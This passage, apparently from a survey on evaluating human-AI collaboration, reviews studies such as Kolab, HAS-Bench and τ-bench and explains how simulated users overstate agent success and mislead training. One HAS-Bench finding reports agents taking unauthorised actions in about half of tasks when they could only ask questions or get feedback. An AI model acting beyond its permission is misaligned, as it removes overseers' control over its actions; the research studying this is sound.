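Kolab, the set of recordings that includes the architect's floor plan, shows what people do with an agent's work after it leaves the chat window. The professionals recorded came from 40 occupations, and each of their problems needed at least an hour of work and five connected steps. Hayati and colleagues labelled what people did with 692 pieces of AI output. People used 66% unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. Legal professionals modified 41%, about twice the share in any other field.

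These figures measure use rather than quality. A busy person may adopt a mediocre draft, and a lawyer may edit a good one out of professional habit. Kolab didn't compare these results with those of the same professionals working alone, so it can't show whether the agent improved them. It does show that satisfaction ratings are hard to automate. People usually gave the collaboration 4 or 5 out of 5, and a program that always guessed the most common rating had a smaller average error than any model given the recordings. GPT-6 was the best at ranking good sessions above bad ones, but its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.38.

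In *HAS-BENCH*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) vary how much the person takes part. Their 397 tasks include customer service, programming, research and bargaining. They define five levels of participation, from an agent working alone to a person who does the work with the agent on call, and test three of them. A language model played the person (GPT-4.1 in the main experiments), so the results concern the structure of the collaboration more than real human ability. The table shows success rates when GPT-4.1 played both the person and the agent.

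| Level of participation | Programming | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Equal partners | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Person leads and agent assists | 63.5% | 70.0% |

Some losses don't show up in the averages. When the person took the lead instead of working as an equal partner, the team completed 27 tasks it had previously failed but failed 13 it had previously completed. In the failures the researchers examined, the simulated person had stepped in too early or added distracting information. Across all five models, equal partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 points over the agent alone, but the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained nothing because it couldn't make use of the help.

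The best kind of participation depended on the problem. When the agent lacked a fact, letting it ask questions recovered 48% of the tasks it had failed alone. When the work needed repeated checking, feedback on drafts recovered 31%, compared with 14% for questions. When an action needed permission, agents that could only ask questions or receive feedback avoided unauthorised actions in about half the tasks, while those that could request approval avoided them in every task.

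HAS-Bench also varied the simulated person's personality while keeping the task, the agent and the person's knowledge the same. Across three personalities, success rates varied by 63 points in bargaining and 33 in research, but by less than 7 in customer service. Two tests that each use only one kind of partner could therefore rank agents quite differently, at least where the partner has room to affect the outcome.

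### Effects on the people in the team

A team can do good work and still become unpleasant to belong to. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) examines this with 905 people in 572 groups. Some groups included AI members, either supportive or contrarian, that people did not detect. The researchers measured psychological safety, the sense that members can speak up without being embarrassed or punished.

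On a creative task, people in groups of two humans and a contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on psychological safety than people in groups of three humans. On an ethics task, the difference was only 0.07, perhaps because people expect disagreement when they discuss ethics. Groups with a supportive AI scored somewhat higher than all-human groups on both tasks, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

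A group can score low on psychological safety without making worse decisions, since a contrarian may catch a mistake that agreeable colleagues would let through. But someone who no longer feels safe could keep a doubt to themselves later, and a score for one task wouldn't reflect that harm. An AI teammate can also affect how the human members treat one another, so researchers testing larger teams need to question everyone, not just the agent's main user.

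### The same person is different the second time

People remember earlier sessions, so researchers can't reset them between runs as they would a program. In CollabSkill, workers trusted agents more after using them, and came to believe that agents could do more on their own. The change was concentrated in the less skilled half, whose trust rose by 1.03 points on the survey's scale, compared with 0.16 for the others. The rating formula treats each person's skill as fixed, so if workers also improved with practice, that improvement would have been left out of the ratings or counted as skill of the agents they used later.

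The usual remedy is to have half the people start with agent A and half with agent B. This cancels the effect of practice if people learn equally from both agents. Suppose that a session with A improves someone's next session by 10 points, while a session with B improves it by only 4. Averaged over both orders, B's score rises by 5 points and A's by 2. B gets a 3-point advantage because people learn more from A. Comparing only first sessions avoids this error but requires twice as many people for the same number of sessions.

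Sometimes a test should also measure how people learn, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues for studying this directly. An agent that seems awkward for an hour may become an excellent partner once people know its habits, while a pleasant one may leave them less able to notice its mistakes. Telling these cases apart takes longer studies, such as *Out of sync* (2026), which followed people working with an AI teammate for five weeks.

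Tests with people are also slow and expensive. CollabSkill paid workers $20 a task, or about $7,700 for its 386 sessions before bonuses. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 65% one would take roughly 1,470 independent sessions per agent, or about $59,000 for two agents at the same rate. Bean and colleagues published their results 16 months after the last participant finished, and developers had released several newer models by then. Developers who want to compare versions every week can't wait that long, so many let a language model play the person.

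## Simulated people in tests and in training

A simulated user is faster and cheaper than a real participant. It keeps no memory between runs, so every version of an agent can be tested with the same user. It also spares people from dealing with half-trained agents.

Language models stand in for people by writing the user's messages and often by judging the result as well. For example, a model rated how engaging CollabLLM's conversations were. Mistakes in the simulated messages change what the agent has to deal with, and mistakes in judging change its score.

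### A τ-bench task from start to finish

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used test of customer service, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one shop task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent sees none of these instructions. It has the shop's policy and some tools for looking up and changing orders. The task should go like this:

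1. Mei asks for the return and the exchange, and the agent confirms who she is and finds the order.
2. The policy allows only one of the two, so the agent works out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
3. Mei chooses the return, the agent records it, and she ends the conversation.
4. A program checks that the final database matches the one correct result and that the agent's messages contain both amounts.

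The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues also measure reliability, the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Reliability would be hard to measure with a real customer, who would know both amounts by the second attempt.

The final check does not cover the simulated user's behaviour. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that, in tests of this kind, the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs.

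### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The researchers scored each simulator with the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores compare behaviour, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares ratings of the finished conversation. For each measured behaviour, the score is

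100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. It wrote messages of three words or fewer only 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a score of 7.

The table compares the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with the agreement between different groups of people.

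| Part of the index | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information they give, and when | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification and uncertainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Overall | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap. Because the index weights all six parts equally, a simulator can lose many points for saying "please" too often, even if this doesn't affect the agent.

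Other differences make the agent's job easier. A person returning an air purifier gave their details as "Daiki Johnson 80273", was unsure which order it was in, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three turns. Simulated users also tended to give too much information at once and push back too little. When something went wrong, people might write "This is ridiculous", while simulated users often apologised or politely suggested another approach.

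More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 overall, compared with 74.7 for the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer GPT models, however, generally scored higher than older ones. One likely reason capability didn't matter more is that developers train models to be clear and helpful, while customers are often unclear or unhelpful.

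GPT-5.1 also rated the agent higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. The participants weren't necessarily right, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record, but their answers show that passing the check is different from satisfying the customer.

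### Whether simulation makes agents look too good

GPT-5.2 succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with GPT-4o as the agent. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate on the 115 shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then chose 18 tasks for people to try, three at each of six difficulty levels, which they defined by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded.

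On the same 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States and 50.0% of the time with simulated users, so simulation overstated the average by only 4.8 points. These rates are not comparable with the 67.0% to 75.9% above, because the 18 tasks include a larger share of hard ones.

The errors at individual levels of difficulty were larger. Seshadri and colleagues measured them with a calibration error:

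calibration error = Σ_i w_i · |success with people − success with simulated users|

where the sum runs over the levels of difficulty, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at level i. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With simulated users, an agent succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, and with people it succeeds at 70% and 30%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20, or 20 points. In the study, the calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the averages.

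Zhou and colleagues found that simulation usually overstates average success across all tasks, which is compatible with Seshadri and colleagues' finding that it understates success on the hardest ones. In the second study, the agent never succeeded with simulated users on the hardest tasks but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

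Part of the understatement probably comes from how the researchers chose the hardest tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Some tasks in the hardest group may therefore be there because of unlucky runs, and the agent would have done better on them in new simulated runs too. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over many simulators to define difficulty.

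A realistic average can also hide differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. With simulated users it succeeded 50.0% of the time, which is close to the rate for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. The gap between the two groups of speakers remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study does not show which features of the conversations caused the difference.

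Simulation can also mislead developers about what to fix. The researchers manually examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of those with people, where misunderstandings and partial answers by the user were more common.

### Customers who can walk away

The people in both studies were also playing assigned roles, so someone told to return an air purifier never decides that it isn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, therefore used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. For a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message at several points in each, and another model classified both this message and the real one.

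The simulated customers closely matched the people who eventually paid. But among people who did not pay, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Simulated customers asked about the price where real ones said "not now" and stopped replying. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced its average error but made its versions of people who did pay too reluctant.

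After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers, so pitching looks more effective in simulation than it is. This matters for any agent whose job includes persuasion. The data come from only one company, and a language model made the classifications, although a second model gave a similar result.

### What an agent learns from an easy partner

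Training doesn't reward an agent for learning to ask for an order number if simulated users always volunteer it, or for learning when to stop selling if they rarely leave.

The experiment by Suh and colleagues shows this effect. People liked an assistant trained with a role-playing model no better than an untrained one. The trained assistant had earned higher rewards with its training partner, but its scores fell sharply when the researchers paired it with the simulator trained on real users' messages. The assistant trained with this second simulator also did well with role-players it had not encountered before. Similarly, in cooperative games, agents trained with only one kind of partner do badly with unfamiliar partners.

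A larger role-playing model did not produce a better assistant, but a larger simulator trained on real messages did. It raised its assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant from 68% to 75% on WildBench, a test based on real requests. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for maths or programming, where a right answer depends less on the conversation.

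In one test, training agents with harder simulated users did not make them better at handling such users. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, replaced each sentence of a simulated user's replies with "inaudible" 40% of the time. Under these conditions, the score of an agent trained with complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on customer-service tasks and from 85.5% to 74.6% on booking tasks. Agents trained with the damaged replies did no better, scoring 39.2% and 74.8%.

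Warning agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask questions roughly five times as often when a reply was missing a sentence, but hardly changed their success. The agents seemed not to recognise what was missing, and they listed as missing about half of the details they had already received.

Bao and colleagues had more success with a method that changes how the agent learns from each step. Before acting, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to get it. Training then compares its actions with those from other attempts that reached the same situation. With sentences deleted from the simulated user's replies, this raised a small agent's success on booking tasks from 72.0% under standard training to 76.8%. Deleting sentences only roughly imitates a vague customer, though, because the simulated user continues as if it had said everything.

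### When simulation is still useful

Simulated users can be useful even when the success rates they produce are wrong. If they raised every agent's score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same. They also let developers find obvious faults early and change one feature of the user at a time. Bao and colleagues, for instance, knew exactly what the user had said and what the agent had received, which would be difficult with human users.

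But simulated users may not help every agent equally. Suppose agent A succeeds 65% of the time with people and agent B 60%. If B is worse at asking for missing details, simulated users who volunteer everything help it more, and the success rates with them might be 75% for A and 78% for B. The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues each tested only one agent with people, so they can't show how often such reversals happen.

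*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 351 real work sessions to compare simulators on this kind of ranking. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like people, so developers need to check a simulator for the purpose it will serve.

The same researchers also tested measures for judging simulators. They planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six, and their combined scores even favoured simulated users who approved broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten when averaged across conversations, but were much worse at telling whether an individual conversation was faulty. For faults in how a simulator played a particular user, a threshold that let through 5% of the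 faulty conversations kept only 10% of the sound ones.

### Better simulators and checks with people

Better instructions are the easiest fix, but they have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also too uncertain, and its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. In a study by Seshadri and colleagues, asking for less politeness made simulation more accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English but less accurate for speakers of Standard American English.

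Training simulators on real users is more promising, though earlier attempts often produced poor role-players. The four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, so a low success rate does not show that a simulator is realistic.

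In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's accounts of why they sent each message. They then rewarded it for 13 realistic behaviours, such as changing its requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. On a version of the User-Sim Index, the simulator scored higher than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Phan and colleagues also report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading models played the user, compared with 63.6% with people. With simulators built for the purpose, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from a stronger agent rather than easier users.

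The new simulator also seems to be a better training partner. Agents that practised with it averaged 29.5 points with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5, and did better with all nine. This is good evidence that they learned habits that work with more than one simulator, but the researchers did not test them with people.

Another fix uses the simulated user's own ratings as the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, assistants trained this way did better on WildBench than those trained with a separate judge, and their training took less computation. Because models tend to rate conversations too highly, this result is worth checking with people too.

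Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly in simulation and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. That set should include easy and hard tasks of every kind, and developers should report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. A check with 100 independent conversations and a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it can reveal a 20-point overstatement but not a 5-point one. If only ten of those conversations come from one group of customers, the margin for that group is about 30 points, so the check could easily miss a gap like the one between the two groups of English speakers.
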